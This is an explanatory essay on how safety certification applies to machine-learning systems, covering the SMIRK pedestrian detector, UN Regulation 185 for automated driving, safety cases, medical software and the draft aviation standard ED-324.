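# Certifying machine learning in safety-critical fields: whole systems, subsystems and processes

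## What certification is and what machine learning changes

Certification is a formal statement by an authority or an accredited body, based on evidence, that something meets set safety requirements. An aircraft's design must be certified before the aircraft may carry passengers. In most countries, new car models, the riskier medical devices and the more dangerous industrial machines also need some form of certification. Certification procedures took shape around products whose makers could specify in advance how each part should behave. They fit machine learning badly, because the software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Engineers and regulators disagree about what a certificate for such a product should cover.

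The New Lines Institute (2026), a US think tank, argues that the difficulty of using machine learning where a failure would hurt someone has sharply limited the technology's productive effects and will continue to do so. The claim about the future is a forecast, and the claim about the past needs qualifying because car makers already depend on machine learning, as the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) acknowledges. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, funded that study, which describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, so its accuracy figures will become outdated sooner than its account of the engineering problem.

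### Who certifies, and what a certificate permits

In aviation, the certifier is a government agency, such as the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. A national approval authority approves cars but leaves the testing to a technical service, often a private laboratory. The US Food and Drug Administration decides on medical devices itself, while EU governments designate private companies, known as notified bodies, to do much the same job. A private firm, such as UL or one of the German TÜV companies, commonly certifies the sensors and controllers of industrial machines, and a national accreditation body vouches for the firm's competence.

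The general vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations. It defines certification as attestation by an independent third party, declaration as a manufacturer's attestation about its own product, and accreditation as attestation that a certifier is competent. American car makers make declarations in this sense when they attest that their own cars meet federal standards. The standard places regulators who protect the public among the "second parties", alongside purchasers and users. Taken literally, this means an aviation authority's certificate would not count as certification, although people in aviation call it that.

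UN Regulation 152, which governs automatic emergency braking in cars and vans, shows what a certificate permits and what it does not cover. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/01* (2021) reproduces its text. A manufacturer applies for approval of a vehicle type, supplies documents that give access to the braking system's basic design, and submits one representative vehicle for testing. If the type passes, the authority issues an approval number, and every vehicle of that type carries a mark with a circled E and the number of the approving country. Other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval. The same country may not give the same approval number to the same vehicle with a different type of emergency braking, so the approval does not cover such variants. The drafters also acknowledge that the regulation cannot cover all traffic conditions, and that weather,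 road surface or the state of the vehicle may prevent a system from achieving the required performance.

A certificate does not settle liability. ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity provides no legal guarantee by itself, and the issuing body can suspend or withdraw it if the product no longer meets the requirements.

### From hazard to certificate

Engineers measure risk by how often harm occurs and how bad it is. They call a system safe when its risk is below a level society will tolerate, so certification does not mean that a product is free of risk. The tolerable level varies with the setting, and the National Academies give the example of the same aircraft in commercial and military use.

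In the process the National Academies describe, work towards approval starts with a team listing hazards and rating how likely and how harmful each would be. The team then devises countermeasures, writes safety requirements, designs and builds the system, verifies and validates it, and monitors and maintains it in use. It documents all of this for whoever must certify the system. Engineers often draw the development part as a V, in which requirements and design go down the left side, from the whole system to its parts, and testing goes up the right side, from the parts back to the whole.

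The braking system SMIRK illustrates the steps. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built it as an open demonstration around a camera-based pedestrian detector, and describe it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). It runs only in a driving simulator, they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle, and no authority has certified it. When radar detects an object ahead, ordinary code estimates the time to collision from distance and closing speed. If the estimate is under four seconds, a trained neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one and further checks find no problem, the car brakes at full power.

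The team's hazard analysis identified two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, which could well be fatal, though the driver can still brake. It might also brake for no reason ("ghost braking"), which can be fatal too, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The team used these hazards to set maximum error rates for the detector. It may miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, and it may raise false detections within 80 metres in at most 0.1 per cent of images.

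Verification checks whether engineers built the system to its requirements, and validation checks whether the result serves its safety purpose. A detector that misses 6 per cent of pedestrians passes verification against the 7 per cent limit, but validation must consider whether that limit protects pedestrians well enough. Borg and colleagues took a related target, 93 per cent accuracy within 80 metres, from a worked example in published guidance rather than deriving it from an agreed tolerable accident rate. They then checked the target in feasibility and system tests.

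Every field uses assurance levels, which are grades that set how much rigour a part needs according to how bad its failure would be. The common industrial scale of safety integrity levels runs from 1 to 4. The National Academies suggest level 1 for traffic lights at a junction and level 4 for an aircraft's electronic flight controls. A higher level means more redundancy, harder testing and stricter design rules.

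An operational design domain is the set of stated conditions in which a system should work. SMIRK's covers only a single-lane rural road with clear markings, in daylight and clear weather, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Even for this small domain, Borg and colleagues produced a large safety case for the detector. They used a University of York method that requires 34 separate items, including requirements, data sets, test results and the arguments that connect them.

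### Tracing a requirement, with code and without

Approval of conventional software depends on traceability, which means that developers link each requirement to a piece of design, each piece of design to lines of code, and each of these to tests. The main standards build on this practice, including DO-178C for airborne software, ISO 26262 for road vehicles, and IEC 61508 for industrial electronics. For the most critical airborne software, developers must also show by test that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

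SMIRK's radar code shows why the method works. The requirement sets a threshold of four seconds, so a reviewer can find the line that compares the estimated time with four, and a tester can try 3.9 and 4.1. If the reviewer finds a line that doesn't correspond to any requirement, someone has to explain what it is for.

The detector must also find pedestrians in any upright pose. The network has 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters, but there is no particular group of them in which a programmer implemented that requirement. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) explain that programmers write conventional software deductively, from rules, whereas training generates the rules inductively, from data, so the specification has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. They reviewed 217 papers from 2015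 to 2020 and found no method that fully certified machine-learning software. In the same year, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) compared the aerospace standards with how engineers develop learned software and set out what a new standard would need. Guidance has advanced since then, but the National Academies still see a need for new standards, regulations and testing methods.

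Borg and colleagues replaced the missing link between requirements and code with a link to data. Their matrix pairs the detector's requirements with requirements on the images, which must, for instance, show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, from every angle, and at every pace from standing to running. Two of the detector's twelve requirements, on processing speed and consistency from frame to frame, have no counterpart in the data. The matrix gives an assessor something to check, but the link is weaker than one to code because images only influence what the program will do, while code determines it.

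**The data are an incomplete specification.** One frame from SMIRK's camera has 752 × 480 pixels, or about 361,000, so no collection can hold more than a tiny fraction of the possible frames. As the National Academies explain, safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples should produce a response between their labels, but nothing guarantees this. Every pedestrian in SMIRK's development images was one of three human figures, two men and a woman. A child appeared only in the images held back for final verification, so the development data did not specify whether a child counts as a pedestrian. Data can also specify things that nobody intended. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background.

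**Errors are expected.** Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors on the training examples, but it rarely eliminates them even there. A National Academies study compares the 97 per cent accuracy of a leading image classifier with a common expectation for safety-critical systems of one error in a billion. On those figures, the classifier errs thirty million times too often. The comparison is loose because the classifier's errors are counted per picture, while engineers usually count errors in safety-critical systems per hour of operation, but no plausible change of units would close so large a gap. The study concludes that learning methods alone cannot close it and that the rest of the system has to.

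How well the rest of the system can compensate for the network's errors depends on whether those errors occur together. SMIRK's camera delivers ten frames a second. If the network had a 7 per cent chance of missing a pedestrian in each frame, independently of the others, the probability of five misses in a row would be 0.07⁵, less than two in a million. But successive frames show the same person in the same clothes against the same background, so whatever caused a miss in one frame will probably cause another in the next. SMIRK's developers therefore wrote a separate requirement for runs of five frames.

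Standard training minimises the average error, so a network can perform badly on rare cases. Suppose children make up 1 per cent of the pedestrians in a data set. Missing half of them raises the average error by only half a percentage point, and training will allow this if it reduces the error from adults by slightly more. Safety engineers give priority to rare cases because accidents cluster in unusual situations. The National Academies favour dividing the operational design domain into scenarios, setting an accuracy target for each, and engineering the data to meet every target, so that the average cannot hide poor accuracy in any scenario.

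**Operating conditions differ from the training data.** Engineers call this distribution shift, and the National Academies distinguish three causes. First, the training data may leave part of the operational design domain uncovered, as when a network trained on clear pictures of stop signs has to recognize them in harsh conditions. Second, the data may come from a simulator, as all of SMIRK's did. Borg and colleagues found that this especially weakened their non-pedestrian examples, which were simple shapes such as cubes and cones. Third, the mix of cases may change. A medical imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients can do worse at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural people, because cases that were rare in training are common there. Distribution shift also affects industrial robots, whose learned systems can become drastically less successful at grasping objects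 when the scene or the shape of the gripper changes.

Conventional products also meet situations that their designers did not foresee. For cars, a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, and it applies to any sensing system that cannot cope with road conditions. Machine learning makes such hazards the normal case and removes one way of finding them early, because engineers cannot read through a large network to spot the gaps. Software that flags unfamiliar inputs helps only partly. The National Academies find that some assumptions behind a learned component's validity cannot be checked before deployment, above all the assumption that the training data vary in every way that matters.

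The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. They want components whose verified accuracy holds across the whole operational domain, which favours certifying the component. But they also warn that components will never be perfect and that system designers must allow for failure, which favours certifying what surrounds the component. They attribute part of the problem to differences in methods, standards and culture between machine-learning researchers and safety engineers, and they call for a new engineering discipline that draws on both fields. They expressly do not urge the public to place broad trust in safety-critical systems with learned components.

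### The object and the evidence

Disputes about certifying machine learning often confuse what is being certified with the evidence that would justify the certificate. ISO/IEC list products, processes, systems, data, designs, people and organisations as possible objects of certification, singly or in combination. The evidence may come from behaviour, such as the detector's miss rate on images it has never processed. It may be a mathematical proof, for example that no change of brightness within a set limit turns a detection into a miss. It may also be an explanation, such as a map of the pixels that led to a particular output, or a record of work, such as the minutes of the meeting that reviewed the data requirements.

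The objection that a neural network cannot be certified because it is a black box is about evidence. The reply that regulators should certify the development process instead changes what is being certified. It answers the objection only if records of careful work are good enough grounds for believing that the product is safe.

Certification of any object can draw on several kinds of evidence. Under UN Regulation 152, authorities approve a vehicle type with regard to its emergency braking, using both track tests and design documents. The safety case for SMIRK covers the pedestrian detector and uses test results and records of inspections and data collection. Borg and colleagues used no formal proofs because they considered testing a much more mature method for this kind of network. Their detector also provides no explanations of its outputs.

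The same pedestrian detector would figure quite differently in each kind of certificate:

- **Whole system:** the car, with its driver, brakes for pedestrians and does not brake for nothing, on the stated roads and in the stated weather.
- **Learned component:** the detector misses no more than its permitted share of pedestrians in images from the operational design domain.
- **Safeguard:** a conventional check blocks the braking command when an object moves as no pedestrian could, whatever the detector's output.
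- **Process:** the developer collected the images, trained the network and tested it by an approved procedure.
- **Organisation:** the company has the staff, audits and incident reporting to keep this version and later ones safe.

One of these statements can be true while another is false. Borg and colleagues tested the detector by comparing each predicted box with a box drawn around the pedestrian's true position. They divided the area the two boxes shared by the total area they covered, and counted any result under 0.5 as a false detection. In one image, the true box was probably too large because of a single stray pixel below the pedestrian's arm, and a sensible prediction scored 0.3. The component test counted this as an error, even though braking would have been right if the person had been in the car's path.

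### Two meanings of "end-to-end"

The phrase "end-to-end" causes similar confusion because it has two meanings. End-to-end certification means showing that the complete chain from sensor input to physical effect is safe. For SMIRK, that chain would run from the radar echo and camera frame to the car stopping in time. Safety engineers have long analysed such chains, whatever components they contain. In an end-to-end learned system, a single trained network does nearly the whole task, such as turning camera images into steering. SMIRK is not such a system, because programmers wrote its collision estimate, plausibility rules and braking command.

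An authority could attempt end-to-end certification of SMIRK. For a fully learned car, it could decline to do so and certify only the process by which the maker trained the network. The claim that "end-to-end systems cannot be certified" may therefore be about the length of the chain being certified or about whether the product is fully learned, and an argument for one reading need not support the other. The two readings are connected in practice because, to certify a part, engineers need a boundary where they can attach a requirement, such as the 7 per cent limit on missed pedestrians at the detector's output. A network that runs from pixels straight to brake pressure may have no such output to measure.

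## Certifying the whole system

Whole-system certification covers the complete product in its conditions of use, together with its users. A regulator who certifies a car this way sets requirements for what it does on the road and doesn't have to divide it into parts, so one certificate could cover a car built from forty software modules or from a single network. This makes the approach attractive for machine learning, although the main argument for it is older and applies to any complicated machine.

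Harm often results from the interaction of parts that each meet their specification. For example, a car resembling SMIRK might be travelling at 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres per second, when its detector recognises a pedestrian 50 metres ahead. The software takes half a second to confirm the detection, the brakes take another quarter of a second to build up pressure, and on this road surface they slow the car at 5 metres per second squared. The car covers 14.6 metres before it begins to slow and needs another 37.8 to stop. The total is 52.4 metres, so the car hits the pedestrian at about 18 km/h. If each part's figure is within its specification, testing the parts one at a time would reveal no fault. An engineer could prevent the accident by giving each part a share of the 50 metres, but working out those shares requires analysing the whole car.

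The whole system includes its users. The FIA, the world federation of motoring clubs, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that a car may be able to perform the driving task while its owner does not know how to operate it safely. The problem grows when users can instruct the car in words. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) develops a safety case for SimLingo, a learned driving system that accepts such instructions, and treats them as a source of hazards that earlier learned systems did not have. A network might flawlessly carry out an instruction to overtake and still cause a crash because it was unsafe to overtake there.

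The public must also be willing to accept the system's risk. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, observe that people tolerate some risk from a technology if they see enough benefit in it. Only the whole product has a benefit to weigh against its risk. A pedestrian detector provides no mobility by itself, and its miss rate means little to the public.

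### The UN rules and where they apply

The most ambitious attempt to certify whole driving systems is a pair of rules that the UN's forum of vehicle regulators adopted on 24 June 2026. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the two texts share their technical content but differ in legal force. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The other text, a global technical regulation, falls under a 1998 treaty whose members also include the United States, China and Canada. Each country can decide whether to turn it into law. Both texts cover systems that can perform the entire driving task within an operational design domain, including systems that sometimes hand control back to a human.

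Regulation 185 is not yet in force, so no authority can have approved a car under it. The Dutch approval of Tesla's learned driving system came under other rules. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the treaty's members of the text on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that opt out. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that it would take effect in about a month.

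Countries will probably take up the rules unevenly. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the regulation to its approval system soon after adoption. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects Britain to align with it within the national scheme of authorisation and operator licensing that Parliament created in 2024. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked for public comments on the template in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). However, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the US law firm Sidley, predicts that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and the UN text leaves far more to judgement.

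### How an approval should work

A manufacturer must show that its automated driving system (ADS) is free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. The more detailed requirements are also mostly qualitative. Sidley quotes one from the draft, which changed little before the vote: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The text sets no numerical performance limits and requires no particular technology.

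A guidance document, which adds no obligations of its own, will supply much of the practical meaning. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. Under wording proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they decided what a competent and careful driver is. They could compare the system with a reference driver, describe the behaviour they expect of a careful driver, or combine the two. The proposal does not presume that any approach is better than another. The authority would therefore judge the manufacturer's explanation of its benchmark as well as the system's performance against it.

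The manufacturer also chooses the operational design domain. Its description must cover places, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic, and the authority assesses the system for those conditions. A company that finds snow too difficult can exclude it if it can show what the car does when snow begins to fall.

The next element is the safety management system, the company's procedures for finding, reducing and monitoring risks from development until the last car leaves the road. Here the authority examines the company rather than the car. Proposals summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would have the authority verify that the company's safety policy sets out principles, lines of responsibility, evidence of commitment and ways of involving staff in a culture of safety. One proposed edit removes a sentence that expects companies to develop competence actively and adds one about "the existence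 and maintenance" of training plans. Auditors can check fairly easily that a plan exists, but it is harder to find out whether the engineers are competent, and auditors would have less reason to do so under this wording.

Evidence about the car itself comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulation can cover far more situations than the other two, but its results are useful only if it resembles the world closely enough. The manufacturer must therefore show what its simulator can reproduce and where its results stop being reliable. The authority judges whether each test environment suits the claim it supports, and it may ask for demonstrations or further tests. The manufacturer still designs the test programme and runs most of it. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs (2026) recommends an international standard for competent laboratories but does not require accreditation under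 it.

The safety case brings this material together to support a main claim, for instance that the car deals safely with pedestrians on rural roads. An argument divides this claim into smaller ones about people crossing, people walking along the verge and people hidden behind parked vehicles, each of which needs evidence. The authority has to decide whether the evidence supports the smaller claims, whether those claims together establish the main one, and what is missing. The draft guidance suggests measuring how much the scenarios cover by driving environment, by the skills the car needs, by type of scenario and by traffic rule. It states that none of these four measures can document coverage alone.

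An assessor then carries out confirmatory tests. The scenarios depend on the system, its domain and the claims in the safety case, and under the draft guidance an assessor may test at or beyond the edge of the domain. This gives the authority some evidence from tests that the manufacturer did not choose. If the car is in a collision during the manufacturer's road tests or the confirmatory tests, the manufacturer must find the root cause. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer must show before approval how it has dealt with the problem.

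The procedure continues after approval. Every car carries a recorder for safety-related data. The manufacturer must monitor the fleet, investigate incidents, report them to the authority and use what it learns to revise its account of the hazards. The authority again depends on the company, which collects the data and makes the first judgement about what happened.

### Why there is no fixed driving test

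The drafters of the new rules deliberately moved away from the pass-or-fail track tests that UN Regulation 152 sets for emergency braking. In March 2026, the drafting group's Japanese co-chair told the forum that the texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

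The co-chair gave no reason in the recorded remarks, but several are easy to find. A braking system has one job, whereas a driving system meets an open-ended variety of situations, and Nolte and colleagues point out that developers cannot foresee them all at the design stage. According to Gardner, automated driving is so complex that regulators regard no single validation method as sufficient. The rules also had to suit both countries where authorities approve cars before sale and countries where manufacturers certify their own. Finally, a published set of tests is a poor way to assess a product that learns, because a manufacturer could train the network on the tested situations until it passed, and the result would reveal little about how it handles others.

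Fixed tests can still be part of certification. Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reports that China has drafted a mandatory national standard that covers the core of the UN text and adds a uniform set of test scenarios. Uniform scenarios let a regulator compare different manufacturers' cars, which is difficult when each company writes its own safety case.

The UN regulation had precedents. European Union rules of 2022 for fully automated vehicles already required a safety management system, assessment of simulation results and reports from cars in use. The American standards body UL had gone further towards a pure safety-case approach in 2020 with UL 4600, a voluntary standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Under UL 4600, the developer writes a safety case for the whole vehicle, including its maintenance and its interaction with people outside it. The standard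 gives long lists of hazards and common mistakes to help the developer find matters it might have overlooked, and an independent assessor examines the case. The developer must also choose safety performance indicators, measurements taken in use that would show if a claim in the case was false. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for road tests and no tolerable accident rate. The UN regulation keeps this general approach and makes legal approval depend on it.

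### What can go wrong with a safety case

A safety case is a piece of advocacy, because the manufacturer wants approval and chooses the claims, the arguments and most of the evidence. British military aviation has suffered from this. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people responsible had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe, and they treated the case as paperwork to confirm that.

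Errors and omissions are harder to catch in a large safety case. SMIRK's was large although it covered only one pedestrian detector in a simulator, and a safety case for a real car has to cover much more. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle engineering company, proposed giving regulators a report on the safety case, because the full cases held by the manufacturer and the operator might be impractical to scrutinise. The regulator would then be reading the manufacturer's summary of its own argument. Reviewing a safety case also requires wide expertise. The glossary of Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021), a British guide for reviewers, lists at least seven methods of analysing hazards and threats.

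Defenders can fairly reply that a safety case puts the reasoning on paper, where others can challenge it. When a car passes a fixed test, nobody has to explain why that test was enough. Defenders can also insist on independent evaluation of the claims, arguments and evidence, which current British military rules require in the UK government's *Type Airworthiness Safety Assessment*. But the Nimrod case also had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had not done its job properly. The better safeguards in the UN scheme are probably the assessor's own tests and the reports from cars in use, because they do not depend on reading a written argument. However, the reports arrive only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

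The term "unreasonable risk" has no number attached. Nolte and colleagues examined two earlier sets of rules, the UN's Regulation 157 and the EU rules of 2022, and found that neither defined safety or risk. Both explained only that a risk is unreasonable when the overall level is higher than with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. More recent drafting is still somewhat vague. Under guidance proposed by SAE International and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a performance problem in service counts as an unreasonable risk if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it presents an unreasonable risk, which is circular.

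Whether a self-driving system passes can depend on which human drivers it is compared with. Suppose human drivers in some country have ten injury crashes for every ten million kilometres, and three of the ten involve a driver who was drunk, speeding or on the phone. Ignoring the distance those drivers covered, careful drivers have about seven. A system with eight is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a careful one. When the Scottish Law Commission reported on possible standards for British law, the average driver and the careful driver were two of its three options. Some of the people it consulted thought all three were too low, and another theme in the responses was the need for a measurable standard.

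An overall level of risk can also fail to show who bears it. A fleet of automated vehicles might halve deaths among its passengers, slightly increase deaths among pedestrians, and still reduce total deaths. According to Nolte and colleagues, Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, and the lawyer William Widen argue that net harm is too narrow a basis for judging such vehicles.

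The lack of a numerical risk limit can reasonably be defended, since test driving before launch could hardly confirm a very low accident rate. Tolerable risk also varies with the setting, so a figure agreed in Geneva might suit neither Tokyo nor rural Finland. Manufacturers can still set numerical targets in their safety cases, and an authority can reject targets that seem too lenient. Nolte and colleagues want regulators to define safety and risk explicitly, so that a company knows what it has to prove. They do not demand a universal figure, which makes their request more modest and harder to refuse.

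Mutual recognition makes vagueness matter more. A manufacturer can apply to whichever authority it expects to be easiest to convince, and the other countries that apply the regulation must accept the result. Authorities can disagree far more about whether an argument is convincing than about whether a car stopped before hitting a dummy. The drafting group has listed a review of the mutual recognition provisions as future work.

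Regulation 185 combines whole-system and process certification. It certifies a vehicle type, but approval also depends on an audit of the manufacturer's procedures and on the company's continued monitoring. The audit matters because the tests are finite and the tolerable risk is not quantified, so the authority must trust the manufacturer to have looked hard for hazards and reported what it found. If cars approved under the regulation turn out to be safe, supporters of process certification will be able to attribute some of that safety to it.

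### The system view in medicine

Sara Gerke and colleagues made a similar case for medicine in *The need for a system view…* (2020), arguing that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should widen their scope from products to systems. A program's effect on patients depends on the doctors who read its output, including their habits and biases. It also depends on the quality of data from outside suppliers, what insurers will pay for, and how courts assign liability when a doctor overrides the software or makes a mistake by following it.

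A program that flags scans showing a possible brain haemorrhage can be equally accurate in two hospitals, yet leave patients with quite different chances. In one hospital a radiologist might open every flagged scan within minutes, while in the other the flags go to a list that nobody watches at night, or the staff have seen so many false alarms that they no longer hurry. A certificate for the program alone would miss this difference, although only clinical evidence can show how large such effects are in practice.

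The practical objection is that no regulator can approve every hospital's workflow. The United States has about six thousand hospitals, which constantly change their staff, scanners and record systems. Congress has also barred the FDA from interfering with a doctor's decision to use a legally marketed device on a patient. Gerke and colleagues recognise that regulating whole systems would be a serious challenge for an agency used to regulating products. Taken literally, their list would also require the FDA to track insurers and courts.

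A regulator can partly assess the whole system by examining a sample of settings. It can require tests with ordinary clinicians as well as the developers' own experts, and make the certificate depend on stated levels of staffing and training. Under the draft UN guidance for cars, manufacturers should likewise test with people who represent the likely users, not just with engineers.

A regulator could go further and split the approval. For automated vehicles, HORIBA MIRA proposed that an authority first approve the vehicle type and then separately approve its deployment, since parts of the safety case depend on where the vehicle is deployed. Factories already do something similar. The company that installs a robot arm in a production line assesses the hazards of the finished installation, regardless of the documents supplied with the arm. In medicine, the FDA might approve the haemorrhage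 program on condition that someone reads flagged scans within a set time, and each hospital would have to show that it meets the condition. Someone would then have to check the hospitals, and two partial certificates would replace a single one for the whole system. The FDA's approval would give little assurance at a hospital that had wrongly been judged to meet the condition.

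## Certifying the learned component

Subsystem certification applies to the learned component rather than the whole product. Engineers analyse the product by established methods to determine what the component must do. They write this down as requirements at the component's boundary, and the certifier checks the component against them.

A component with a defined input and output is much easier to test than an aircraft. An airport sign detector can process a million recorded images overnight, including snowstorms and low sun that a test pilot might wait months to encounter. Its failures are also easier to trace. If a complete car fails to brake, the fault may lie in the camera, the network, the filtering software or the brakes, but if the detector misses a sign in a clear recorded image, the fault is probably in the detector itself.

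The boundary also divides responsibility between aircraft makers and the suppliers from whom they buy much of their equipment. A supplier cannot analyse an aircraft it did not design, and the aircraft maker may never see the supplier's training data. They can agree on a maximum miss rate under listed conditions, which the supplier must meet and the maker can rely on. The supplier is responsible if the detector exceeds that rate. If the detector meets it and the aircraft is still unsafe, the maker probably set the wrong requirement.

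Everything outside the boundary stays under rules that engineers and authorities already know. Those rules draw on decades of accident investigation, which is a good reason not to rewrite them all for one new part.

### The machine learning constituent

Aviation has developed this approach in the most detail. In 2019 SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee of manufacturers, authorities and universities. Its draft standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee outlined the seventh draft to American regulators in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025).

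The draft applies to the machine learning constituent, a bounded set of one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run. The constituent may be hardware, software or both, and is "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". The processing is included because even a good network will give bad answers if the code that crops and resizes its images is wrong.

Aviation engineers use "item" for a bounded piece of hardware or software that they treat as one unit. A constituent can contain several items. In a sign detector, for example, the network might run on a graphics chip while separate conventional programs prepare the images and filter the results. A constituent can also be part of a single item, such as a small network inside a large program that manages fuel. In that case, developers follow the new rules for the constituent and the old rules for the rest of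 the program.

A learned component's requirements are derived from those of the larger system. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the French-Canadian research programme DEEL, describes the usual process, which follows existing standards for aircraft development and safety assessment. Engineers define the aircraft's main functions, break them down, and assess how serious the loss of each would be. That severity, along with any protection that the system's architecture provides, determines an assurance level from E, the lowest, to A. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace Systems* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), by NASA researchers and contractors, lists the resulting requirements for the learned component, which cover its performance, tolerances, operational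 design domain and data, as well as the model and the learning process.

The developers then collect data and train and test the model, a process called learning assurance. Once the trained model no longer changes, conventional standards apply again. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which describes a processor design for running learned models, compares the sequence to a W. The first V covers the design and validation of the model, and the second covers its implementation and verification on the aircraft's own hardware, where developers can reuse DO-178C for software and its hardware counterpart, DO-254. Between the two, programmers often prune or otherwise alter a network to make it run on an aircraft computer, so Agogino and colleagues want them to repeat the performance tests on the converted version.

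EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) called the draft a "process standard". The certifier would judge a bounded component, but much of the evidence would be records of how the developers made it.

### A late standard with a low ceiling

The committee has not yet published ED-324. In mid-2025, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which lists the working group's documents, gave the end of that year as the target. By August the target had moved to June 2026, and the committee was still dealing with about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counted ED-324 among the standards under development, and the latest version of the *WG-114* page still marks it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Publication will not make it binding or sufficient by itself, because an aviation authority must first accept it as a way of complying with the law.

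The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning that ends before deployment. Developers train the model on labelled examples, fix its parameters and install it. This excludes systems that keep learning in service, which could drift from what the certifier approved, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. EUROCAE plans a study by mid-2027 of what the standard would need to cover reinforcement learning. The first issue also leaves out information security and human factors, although a learned component can hardly be safe if an attacker can fool it or a pilot misreads its output.

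The other limit is assurance level C, so developers cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment calls for level A or B. On large aircraft, level C corresponds to failures that regulators class as major, which significantly reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload. Such failures should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. SAE International and EUROCAE justify the level C limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology, and describe their approach to putting it into aircraft as incremental and cautious.

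This is a sensible way to gain experience, but it leaves out the applications that are hardest to certify. The first issue does not cover a component whose error alone could bring down an aircraft. Because the level depends partly on architecture, a designer may be able to bring such a component within the limit by adding independent protection, and much of the safety will then come from that protection.

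Speakers from Airbus, Thales, Collins Aerospace and the European regulator agreed at a symposium in spring 2026 that the draft ED-324 suits data-driven systems while keeping aviation's level of safety, according to EUROCAE (2026). One of them, Sandrine Serres of Airbus, co-chairs the group writing it. By contrast, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence and recommends new standards specific to AI.

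### Passing a safety target down

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) explains that aviation engineers give hardware a maximum probability of failure but give software only an assurance level. Software standards deliberately avoid failure rates and rely on rigorous work to find and remove mistakes. A trained network will make errors however carefully people work, so Pai expects regulators to demand both an assurance level and a permitted failure rate for learned components.

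The committee's presentation describes a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, but it also equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of error. These statements are compatible only if "correct" means "within the permitted error rate", which is close to Agogino and colleagues' definition. Whether a model counts as correct then depends heavily on how engineers set that rate.

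Suppose a detector examines ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, and its failure is classed as major, with a limit of one in 100,000 flight hours. If any wrong output caused the failure, the permitted error rate would be 10⁻⁵ ÷ 36,000, or about 3 in 10 billion per image. The image classifier that the National Academies cite is 97 per cent accurate, so it errs about 100 million times as often.

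Engineers can allow a higher error rate per image by filtering the outputs. If the system reacts only after five wrong outputs in a row, and each image has an independent probability *p* of being wrong, a run of five starts at any given image with a probability of about *p*⁵. Setting *p*⁵ equal to 3 in 10 billion gives a *p* of about 0.012, or one wrong image in 80. This is about 44 million times the error rate allowed without the filter, but the filter delays the system's reaction by half a second.

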